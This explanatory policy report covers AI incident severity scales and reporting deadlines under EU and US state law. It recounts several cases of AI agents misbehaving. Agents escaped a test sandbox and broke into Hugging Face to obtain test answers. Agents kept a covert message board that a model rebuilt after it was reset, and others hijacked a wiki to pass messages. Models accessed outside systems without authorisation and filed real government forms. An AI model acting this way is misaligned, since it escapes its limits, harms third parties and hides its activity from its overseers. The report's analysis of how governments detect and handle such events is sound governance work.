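# Severity scales and activation thresholds for declaring an AI incident

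## How an AI event becomes a government emergency

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Companies handle most incidents themselves, for example by withdrawing a faulty chatbot, refunding a customer or sometimes reporting to a regulator. A few are too large or move too fast for companies to handle alone, and a government then has to decide whether to activate the crisis committees, operations rooms and special powers it keeps ready for floods, epidemics and cyberattacks.

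Fields with longer experience of disasters have two tools for deciding when an event becomes an emergency. A severity scale ranks how bad an event is or could become; a well-known one rates nuclear accidents from 1 to 7. An activation threshold is the condition at which a government starts using its crisis arrangements. For AI, both are new and little developed. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared AI rules in California and the EU with those of public health, finance, nuclear power and other fields. It found no working criteria for when an AI incident should pass from national handling to international coordination.

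### From detection to standing down

The process has six steps. Someone detects the event and reports it to an authority, which rates its severity. Officials then activate crisis arrangements, ministries and companies act, and the government finally stands down.

In a hypothetical case, a developer supplies a language model to firms that make hospital software. Late on a Sunday it releases an update that makes the model misread some dates. By Monday morning the scheduling software in sixty hospitals has double-booked operating slots and dropped dozens of dialysis appointments. Ward clerks notice first and call the software firm, which spends half the day searching its own code before it suspects the model. The developer hears of the fault only then, and nobody thinks of telling the government until after that.

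The slow start is realistic. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), a record of a closed-door session of 36 experts, describes AI incidents as surfacing mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. This was the experts' impression, and they had not counted incidents. The pattern they described explains why so many proposals concentrate on the second step. Under the scheme in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), a company must notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that the agency can coordinate containment if needed. In the hospital case, this time limit, or reporting clock, would start on Monday afternoon, when the developer learns of the fault, although the clerks knew at seven in the morning.

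Restoring the software may not end an AI emergency. Suppose that once the report arrives, an official rates the disruption, the health ministry opens a crisis cell, and the developer restores the old version of the model while hospitals work from paper lists. The software may run properly within days, while patients who lost their operating slots wait for weeks. Gomez and colleagues found the same gap in the EU's resilience rules for banks and other financial firms. The rules require firms to set targets for how fast they restore their systems and data, but meeting those targets does not mean the damage to customers can be reversed.

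These steps can happen in a different order. A ministry may open its crisis cell before anyone has rated the event, and it may learn of the event from a journalist before it hears from the company.

### Incident, hazard, emergency, crisis

A common starting point for the vocabulary is the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Writing for it, Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, first separate harm that has happened from harm that could happen, and then grade each by seriousness:

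- An **AI incident** is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI directly or indirectly causes harm. The harm may be to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and other legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment.
- A **serious AI incident** involves a death or serious harm to health, a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment.
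- An **AI disaster** is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources.
- An **AI hazard** is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. A **serious AI hazard** could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

The definition of an incident is very wide. Harm to health includes harm to mental health, and harm to property includes financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation, so a chatbot that loses a shop some money can qualify. Unlike the other terms, "disaster" depends on how large the harm is relative to the capacity to cope with it. The same scheduling failure could be a disaster on an island with two hospitals but only a temporary disruption in a large country.

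A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have caused an incident but did not, such as a clerk spotting the double booking before either patient reaches the operating theatre. Perset and Aranda classify it as a hazard, while Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count it as an incident. In Wei and Heim's scheme, a flaw in a system is a hazard, which becomes a situation when it is exposed to the outside world, and a situation can then produce a near miss or a harm event. The misreading of dates was therefore a hazard while the update was still on the developer's servers and became a situation on Sunday night. A law that obliges companies to report "incidents" would cover the clerk's discovery under Wei and Heim's definition but not under the OECD's.

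A second set of terms sorts events by how fast they move and how far they spread. Gomez and colleagues take these terms from Nguyen, who proposed them in 2025 for The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. In Nguyen's terms, an AI incident is limited in scope, is recoverable and does not spill over widely. An AI emergency moves faster and needs immediate national or even international intervention. An AI crisis, the most severe stage, is a disruption that causes large-scale harm and often crosses borders or sectors. Crisis preparedness is the capacity to stop the lesser stages from growing into a crisis, and to limit the damage if they do.

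The same event can be classified differently under the OECD's terms and Nguyen's. At noon on Monday, no patient has been harmed and the disruption is reversible, so under the OECD's terms this is an ordinary incident. If the faulty update is still reaching new hospitals and nobody knows why, Nguyen would have grounds to call it an emergency. If pharmacies and ambulance dispatchers turn out to use the same model, it may be becoming a crisis. Nguyen's terms are closer to what a duty officer needs to know, but neither set includes numbers, and Gomez and colleagues warn that thresholds in untestable terms are hard to apply under time pressure.

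### Four decisions that are easy to confuse

People who ask whether an AI event is "an emergency" may be asking whether the company must report it, how severe it is, whether the government should start crisis coordination, or whether an official should declare a legal emergency. The answers to these questions depend on different facts.

A reporting threshold, the condition that obliges someone to tell an authority, depends on who needs to know, which can differ from how severe the event is. Under a 1986 convention, states must notify the International Atomic Energy Agency of any nuclear accident whose radiological consequences could cross a border, however mild it is at home. The seven-level scale came four years later, and governments use it to inform the public. A country can therefore have to notify its neighbours of an accident that scores low on the scale.

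The level of coordination needed depends on whether bodies that normally work separately now have to work together. International humanitarian agencies once sorted crises into three levels. In 2018 they replaced these with a single yes-or-no decision on whether to scale up, based on scale, urgency, complexity, capacity and risk of failure. The last two criteria describe the responders at least as much as the event. The EU similarly separates its response to cyber incidents, with one network for technical response, another for operational coordination and a forum for political decisions. The operational network steps in when an incident exceeds one member state's capacity to respond or significantly affects two or more member states.

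A declaration is a formal statement by a named official that an emergency exists. It is useful because it unlocks something, usually money or legal powers that ordinary law does not give.

In the hospital case, the answers can differ if the country's reporting rule, like the EU's, covers a disruption of critical infrastructure only when it is serious and irreversible, and if officials rate severity by the harm done so far.

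| Version of the event | Must the company report it? | How severe? | Crisis coordination? | Legal emergency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixty hospitals are working on paper, nobody is hurt and nobody knows the cause | No | Moderate | Yes: hospitals, software firms and cyber investigators need one picture | No: ordinary powers are enough |
| One patient dies after a dropped dialysis session, and the developer has already fixed the fault everywhere | Yes | Serious | No: little is left to coordinate | No |
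| Nobody is hurt, but the developer is abroad and refuses to withdraw the update | No | Moderate | Yes | Perhaps, if only emergency law lets the government block the model |

The death is the most serious of these events, but it needs the least government crisis response. Emergency powers might be justified only in the version with the foreign developer's refusal, even though that refusal has hurt nobody.

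Some systems deliberately combine these decisions. The EU's financial rules use one classification both to rate an incident and to decide whether a firm must report it, and the United States treats a cyber incident as nationally significant at Level 3 or above on its severity schema. A single test is quicker to learn and leaves less to argue about during an emergency. But an event with little confirmed harm and a great need for coordination, like the one in the first row of the table, can fall below the threshold.

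### Why AI strains plans made for other hazards

Governments mostly prepare by ranking hazards by likelihood and impact, then planning for those at the top. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that AI fits this method badly. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an assessed likelihood below one in 100,000 years. It also treats AI as a chronic driver of other risks rather than an acute event like a flood. This gives officials little reason to plan for a sudden AI emergency. Even plans for a top-ranked hazard can fail to anticipate the form an emergency takes. Influenza topped the UK risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not foresee the symptomless transmission of COVID-19.

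An alternative is to start from a scenario and ask what the state would have to be able to do. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. The government would need to know who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers it would need to shut the machines down. We can see that these questions lack answers without estimating how likely the scenario is. In a pilot, the team judged that existing institutions could partly handle AI-enabled biological and cyber threats but were much less ready for a loss of control over an AI system. The pilot covered only 13 of 65 government capabilities, with no more than two ratings of each, so the result is at most suggestive.

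The old plans fit AI incidents badly, partly because these incidents can spread so quickly. An epidemic passes from person to person, so health officials can measure its growth and prepare the next town while they treat the first, but a model update reaches every customer at once. The closest precedent is NotPetya, malicious software that struck almost simultaneously across shared infrastructure and did more than $10 billion of damage worldwide. Gomez and colleagues cite it as a case with no detection window. The Future Society similarly says that a faulty AI system on millions of devices can do widespread harm before anyone recognises what is happening.

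Knowledge of the event can also be split between companies. Developers understand how a model behaves, while the businesses that deploy it see what happens to people, and confidentiality clauses in their contracts often stop them from comparing notes. The hospital clerks saw the harm but not its cause. More often, Gomez and colleagues argue, the early signs appear only to the developer, which has the least institutional incentive to report them. One of their test cases is a campaign in which Chinese state-linked hackers used Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic, to attack critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign. If the company had missed it or kept quiet, the governments of the target countries would have had to find the intrusions themselves. This supports making reports compulsory, though developers still could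 not report what they cannot see.

Cyber response plans, the most obvious existing plans for AI events, assume that a computer system is the victim of an attack. The EU's cybersecurity directive, for instance, classifies harm by its effect on the availability, authenticity, integrity and confidentiality of data and services. In the hospital case, the servers are running and nobody has broken in or stolen anything. A lawyer might call the wrong bookings a loss of integrity, but a cyber team would find no intruder to expel, because the AI itself is causing the problem. Wei and Heim similarly distinguish security incidents, in which outsiders compromise an AI system, from safety incidents, which the system itself causes. They noted that the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan seemed mostly concerned with security when it called for a federal capacity to respond to AI incidents.

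One remedy is to list AI separately in the national emergency plan. China did so in February 2025, when its National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), Chinese authorities are concerned with catastrophes worse than those software malfunctions ordinarily cause. An article in The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, urged Australia to do the same because the country's crisis framework is organised by hazard, with a designated lead for each.

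Some experts at The Future Society's session preferred that governments add capacity as real incidents showed the need, because they thought precautionary requirements were burdensome, speculative and hard to sustain politically. But the skills take years to develop. Aviation and nuclear operators must rehearse their emergency plans, while many organisations that use AI have never tried theirs. According to the session's record, confusion over who is in charge wastes critical time.

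## What must be reported in the European Union, and how fast

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. High-risk systems include those for sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and those that keep a regulated product safe. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", to report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. In the hospital case, the firm that sells the scheduling software would be the provider of a system, the hospitals its deployers, and the developer the provider of the underlying model.

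Both duties cover only a "serious incident". Article 3(49) defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of four kinds of harm:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

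The wording closely follows the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident. The Act does not require anyone to report lesser incidents or near misses, so if a clerk spots the double booking in time, the provider does not have to report it.

### How the Commission reads the definition

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains the definition phrase by phrase. It covers only high-risk systems, so it applies to general-purpose models at most by analogy. The draft sets a low bar for a malfunction, counting misclassifications, a marked drop in accuracy and temporary downtime. Whether an incident must be reported therefore depends mostly on the harm.

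Under the draft, a malfunction "directly or indirectly" causes harm if the harm would not have occurred in the same form without it, or probably would not have. Harm still counts if a person made the final decision. If a doctor relies on software that misread a scan and gives the wrong treatment, the provider must report the injury. The Commission would limit this to cases where people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a foreseeable way, and would exclude harm from users' unexpected errors. A provider could therefore dispute whether an error was unexpected, for example by claiming that any competent clerk would have noticed the wrong dates.

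The threshold for harm to health is low. A hospital admission or a longer stay is enough, so one dialysis patient who spends an extra night on a ward after a dropped appointment could make the hospital case reportable. The disruption of sixty hospitals working from paper would not be enough, because it is reversible. The draft's examples of irreversible damage include contaminated water, patient records that nobody can reconstruct, and a power substation that would take years to replace. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, has a much wider test, which treats an incident as significant if it has caused or could cause severe operational disruption. The same outage can therefore be reportable as a cyber incident but not as an AI incident.

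The Act does not include the word "serious" in the fundamental-rights category, so a literal reading would make every breach reportable. To avoid excessive reporting, the Commission proposes in its draft to count only breaches that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, such as a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. The draft also gives the example of a person who is refused a loan because a scoring system wrongly flagged them as unreliable. It presents this as indirect harm, but a single refusal would not meet the large-scale requirement.

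Damage to property is serious when the owner can no longer use it for its intended purpose. The cost should exceed 5% of the purchase price, but cost alone does not make the damage serious. The Commission also wants providers to consider cultural value and people's livelihoods. For environmental damage, it borrows tests from existing environmental law, such as how long the damage lasts and whether it is reversible.

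### The clocks in Article 73

The deadlines are in Article 73, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* reproduces in full. A provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Even if it has not found the cause, it must normally report within 15 days of becoming aware of the serious incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and the duty to report immediately then begins as soon as the provider suspects a link. The limit is two days for an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states.

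The clock may start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident. Article 73 refers to the moment when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, but does not specify when the deployer's awareness counts. The draft guidance is inconsistent, mentioning only the provider in one paragraph and "provider/deployer" in another. In the hospital case, using the deployer's awareness could move the start of the clock by several hours, although the clerks knew only about a booking problem and had no reason to think it was an AI incident.

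Companies can send an incomplete first report and fill it in later, which makes the short deadlines more realistic. Under the Commission's draft, a provider that cannot yet tell after two days whether a disruption is irreversible should still send an initial report. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* sets a shorter limit of 24 hours.

The market surveillance authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures under the EU's general product rules, which allow it to order a withdrawal or recall. It must also notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, even if it takes no action itself. If the report concerns fundamental rights, the authority must inform the national bodies that protect them.

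The provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. During the investigation, it must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The Commission's draft counts software updates among such alterations. A company that wants to restore the old version of a model during an emergency may therefore have to notify the authority first. A quick message should be enough, because the article does not require the authority's consent.

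Under Article 73, the provider of an AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, reports only breaches of fundamental rights. A death would reach the authorities through medical-device law, so an official who counted only AI Act reports would miss it.

### What applies in December 2026

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably binds almost nobody yet because the Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. This amending law, which the EU adopted in July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved those rules to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, so it did not change the date for Article 73, which is in Chapter IX.

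However, the postponed sections include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, and Article 73 applies to the providers of those systems. Under Article 111(2), which the Omnibus also rewrote, the Act will apply to high-risk systems that reached the market before the new dates only if their makers significantly change the design afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Article 111(2) therefore makes it hard to argue that a provider whose product is plainly on the high-risk list should already report, even though no provision suspends Article 73 by name.

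The Omnibus also changed where some reports will go. When one company makes both the model and the system built on it, that company will generally report serious incidents to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the information to the authority in the company's home country. The same applies to AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. In the hospital case, the software firm and the developer are separate companies, so a report would still go to the national authority.

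The guidance was also late. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the draft came out that September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*). At the end of May 2026 the Commission's page still offered only the draft, and it is unclear whether a final text has followed. The 5% test and the large-scale test are therefore best read as indications of the Commission's thinking, which could still change.

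### The clocks for the most capable models

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and to report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay", but it sets no number of days. The duty is already in force, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reporting deadlines in Commitment 9 of its safety and security chapter. The code is voluntary, and companies can sign it to show that they comply.

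| What happened | Article 73: high-risk systems | The Code: most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days | No separate clock |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate clock | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |
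| The clock starts when | the provider, or where applicable the deployer, becomes aware of the serious incident | the company becomes aware that its model was involved |

The main difference is the five-day deadline. The Code lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately from the four harms in Article 3(49). These breaches include cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model.

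After the first report, signatories must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must describe the chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it and the root cause. They must also look for incidents beyond their own systems, in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users a way to report problems. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*).

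The law firm act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. Companies may not trust this, because the Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a detailed report could help it build a case.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 an event occurred that the drafters of these rules had apparently not expected. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes agents built on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. Researchers had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment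 with no internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to obtain the test answers.

According to the law firm HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on one of Hugging Face's systems. The agents then took over a server, collected passwords and access keys, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

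Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI has said that it learned of the problem only from that disclosure. If its awareness began on 16 July, the Code's five-day deadline would have fallen on the day of the announcement. But OpenAI had already seen signs of trouble. According to Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI staff explained at a conference in August that the agents had been using an internal software tool as a message board to share ways of breaking out. OpenAI found the board and reset it, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. The break-in at Hugging Face followed. Because the deadline depends on when a company becomes aware of an incident, a company that misjudges such signs gets more time to report.

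#### What the AI Office received

JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed EU officials of their incidents. In Anthropic's case, one of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Euronews followed in October with *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Constantin's summary of that article in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

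The AI Office has not published its reasons. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that its requests to AI companies covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites Bloomberg's reporting that officials also wanted more detail on the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. This suggests that the voluntary documents left out facts officials would need to judge how serious the events were for Europe.

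Euronews described the requests as an investigation, but a Commission spokesperson said in early December that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January.

#### Did the law require a report?

Küsters argues that the event probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the reporting duty in Article 55(1)(c) covers models already on the market. The evaluation was internal, and the model mainly responsible was never released.

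This argument has two weak points. First, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, pointed out that it is unclear how this limit applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. An evaluation that reaches another company's servers is hard to describe as contained. Second, if OpenAI had already put GPT-5.6 Sol on the EU market, it already owed the duties in Article 55 for that model, whatever the status of the other one.

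Even without the exemption, the break-in does not clearly match any of the four harms. Nobody died, and there is no public evidence that Hugging Face suffered irreversible damage. The stolen passwords might point to a breach of data-protection rules, which protect a fundamental right, but a large-scale breach would be hard to show. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits much better, and OpenAI has signed the Code. It is less clear whether a voluntary code can require signatories to report something that the Act's definition leaves out.

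The Commission may find it easier to enforce the duty to assess and reduce risks than the duty to report. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Legal experts had questioned that reading in October. If it holds, the Commission could penalise the companies without settling whether they had to report the incidents.

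A second OpenAI case shows how unclear the boundary is. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for about two months to pass messages to one another, in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI filed an incident report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the Commission confirmed the filing but would not say when the report had arrived. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which obligation it fell under. Nobody has shown any measurable harm, so no reporting deadline clearly applied. On the public evidence, the break-in led to voluntary documents rather than an incident report.

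Küsters wants the Commission to state, either in the Code or in guidance on Article 55, how companies should report serious incidents in pre-release tests. He points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. The comparison fits because AI companies run their most demanding tests on unreleased models.

### Where a report goes next

Under Article 73, reports follow a route designed for unsafe products, from the provider to the national authority and then to the Commission. Under Article 55, they go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, the national authorities responsible for the AI Act. Neither article requires officials to alert the EU's cyber response networks or its forum for political decisions, though they may do so informally.

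Under the draft guidance, an incident reported under cybersecurity rules may also need an AI report. If a hospital reports a severe disruption under the cybersecurity directive, a high-risk AI system caused it, and the damage is irreversible, the provider that learns of this should also file under the AI Act. The draft has no step for sending AI reports to the cyber authorities.

In the hospital case, suppose a patient has been harmed, Article 73 fully applies, and the software firm reports on Wednesday. The market surveillance authority would have until the following Wednesday to act on the software. It would have to tell the Commission at once, but Article 73 would not require it to tell the health ministry.

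## What must be reported in the United States, and how fast

In California, companies required to report an AI incident must notify the Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. EU reports go to market surveillance authorities, which are much further removed from emergency response. But California's list of reportable events is far narrower than the EU's.

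State law matters because Congress has passed nothing comparable. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 30 November 2026) found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report when an AI agent breaks out of its limits. New York and Illinois have adopted essentially California's definition with a shorter deadline, effective at the start of 2027. The White House has also demanded reports since October but cited no statute.

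### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. It covers developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. These developers must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four events:

| Event | Does someone have to be hurt? |
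|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Yes: death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Yes, unless the harm is to property |
| Loss of control of a model | Yes: death or bodily injury |
| A model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it |

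Under the injury requirement, a developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights to California until someone died or was injured, even if the model could help with biological weapons. The EU's Code of Practice gives its signatories five days to report a theft of weights.

"Catastrophic risk" is a defined term. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or the model's use, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

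- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out risks from lawful federal activity and from information that is already publicly available.

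The figures describe potential harm, and most reportable incidents do not have to reach them. A model's deception of its developer can be reportable even if it harms nobody, provided it shows that a disaster on this scale has become materially more likely. The developer judges this first, because nobody else is likely to know about the deception.

The wording is less clear for harm that has already happened. If a model helps someone release a pathogen that could have killed thousands, but twelve people fall ill, the developer could argue that a catastrophic risk "materialises" only when the harm passes one of the two figures. An official could answer that the Act requires harm resulting from such a risk but sets no minimum for that harm. The text supports either reading, and a company that prefers not to report has reason to choose the first.

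### Events that California's definition misses

In the hospital case, sixty hospitals working from paper would not be a reportable incident in California or the EU. If a patient died after a dropped dialysis session, the EU's Article 73 would require a report within 10 days, once its rules for high-risk systems apply. Under SB 53, the death would count only if it resulted from a "loss of control", which the Act does not define. Few people would use that phrase for a model that malfunctions by misreading dates.

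The Hugging Face break-in comes closer to meeting the reporting threshold. It was a loss of control in any ordinary sense, but nobody was hurt, so it would have to qualify as deception. OpenAI had not designed its test to provoke deception, so the exception for such tests would probably not apply. Someone would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI rather than just evaded it, and that the episode demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. Both points are arguable. Fischer and Presta conclude that no break-out so far has clearly met the threshold.

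The narrow definition can be defended. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted text, includes the legislature's findings, which describe a law aimed at serious risks from the most advanced systems that avoids burdening smaller companies. An emergency office that received many reports of minor faults might also overlook a serious one. But the definition excludes many events that could warn of a disaster, such as a theft of weights that has not yet hurt anyone.

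### California's clocks

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must report this within 24 hours. The developer must decide which authority is appropriate for the urgent report, such as the police or a public safety agency.

The 24-hour rule shortens the deadline only for incidents that must already be reported. If the hospital model's developer learned on Monday afternoon that dialysis patients might die that night, SB 53 would not require it to notify anyone, because the misread dates are not one of the four kinds of incident. Other laws might require it to do so.

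The report is short and gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident was associated with the company's internal use of the model. The developer can amend it later. Members of the public can also file reports. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries could warn officials of a problem before an incident, though the developer writes them.

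The Office of Emergency Services must review what developers send. It may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing trade secrets and national security. The Act sets no severity levels and no threshold at which a report should lead the office to activate its own emergency arrangements. A duty officer who received a report of a model evading its developer's control would have to improvise or use the general emergency plan.

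The public would learn little from these reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the office must give the governor and legislature a yearly summary of the incidents in anonymised, aggregated form.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act's text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same four kinds of incident and the same catastrophic-risk figures as California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315, the third state law built on this template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

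The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* differ in how fast incidents must be reported and to whom.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Now | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| The clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
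| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Normal recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| First yearly summary for legislators | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

The event that starts the clock matters as much as the number of hours allowed. Under California's rule, a company could claim that it did not discover a critical safety incident until its engineers finished investigating. A "reasonable belief" standard makes that harder to argue, because the 72 hours begin once the known facts point to an incident, even if the cause is still unclear.

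In New York, reports go to an office within a financial regulator. The office may forward them to other government bodies but does not have to, however severe the incident. The Act lists factors it may consider, including the incident's severity, any continuing risk and the need to coordinate with other agencies. These factors resemble criteria for crisis coordination more closely than anything in SB 53 does. In Illinois, as in California, reports go to the state's emergency managers, and in Illinois they also go to the Attorney General.

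All three states can impose civil penalties. In New York and Illinois, a large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. "Large" again means annual revenue above $500 million, so smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but do not face this penalty. Both laws state that a fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. Without that rule, a stock-market reaction to an AI incident could easily exceed the $1 billion damage threshold.

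### Twenty visa applications and a false murder tip

In October Anthropic disclosed incidents that none of these laws would clearly have required it to report. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

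The other case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press report, explains that the model was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form saying it might have information about a case. The site's records marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police.

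Hoefer observes that the Philadelphia episode involves at least three clocks, which run from the event to its detection, from detection to the report, and from the report to public disclosure. Anthropic detected both sets of events in late September. It told the Philadelphia police on 7 October and the State Department on 8 October, and it published its own account on 9 October.

| | Visa application in May | 19 visa applications in August | False tip on 18 July |
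|---|---|---|---|
| Event to detection | 4 to 5 months | 3 to 8 weeks | About 10 weeks |
| Detection to report | 1 to 2½ weeks | 1 to 2½ weeks | 1 to 2½ weeks |
| Report to public disclosure | 1 day | 1 day | 2 days |

*Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip. The full gap between the tip and the report was 81 days, and most of it passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. Reporting deadlines govern only the time between detection and report, so a 72-hour deadline would have led Anthropic to tell the police at most about two weeks sooner. To shorten the time before detection, a rule would have to require companies to monitor what their models do during tests.

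The recipients could not have shortened the delay much themselves, because the police took the tip for spam and the State Department had only a few incomplete forms.

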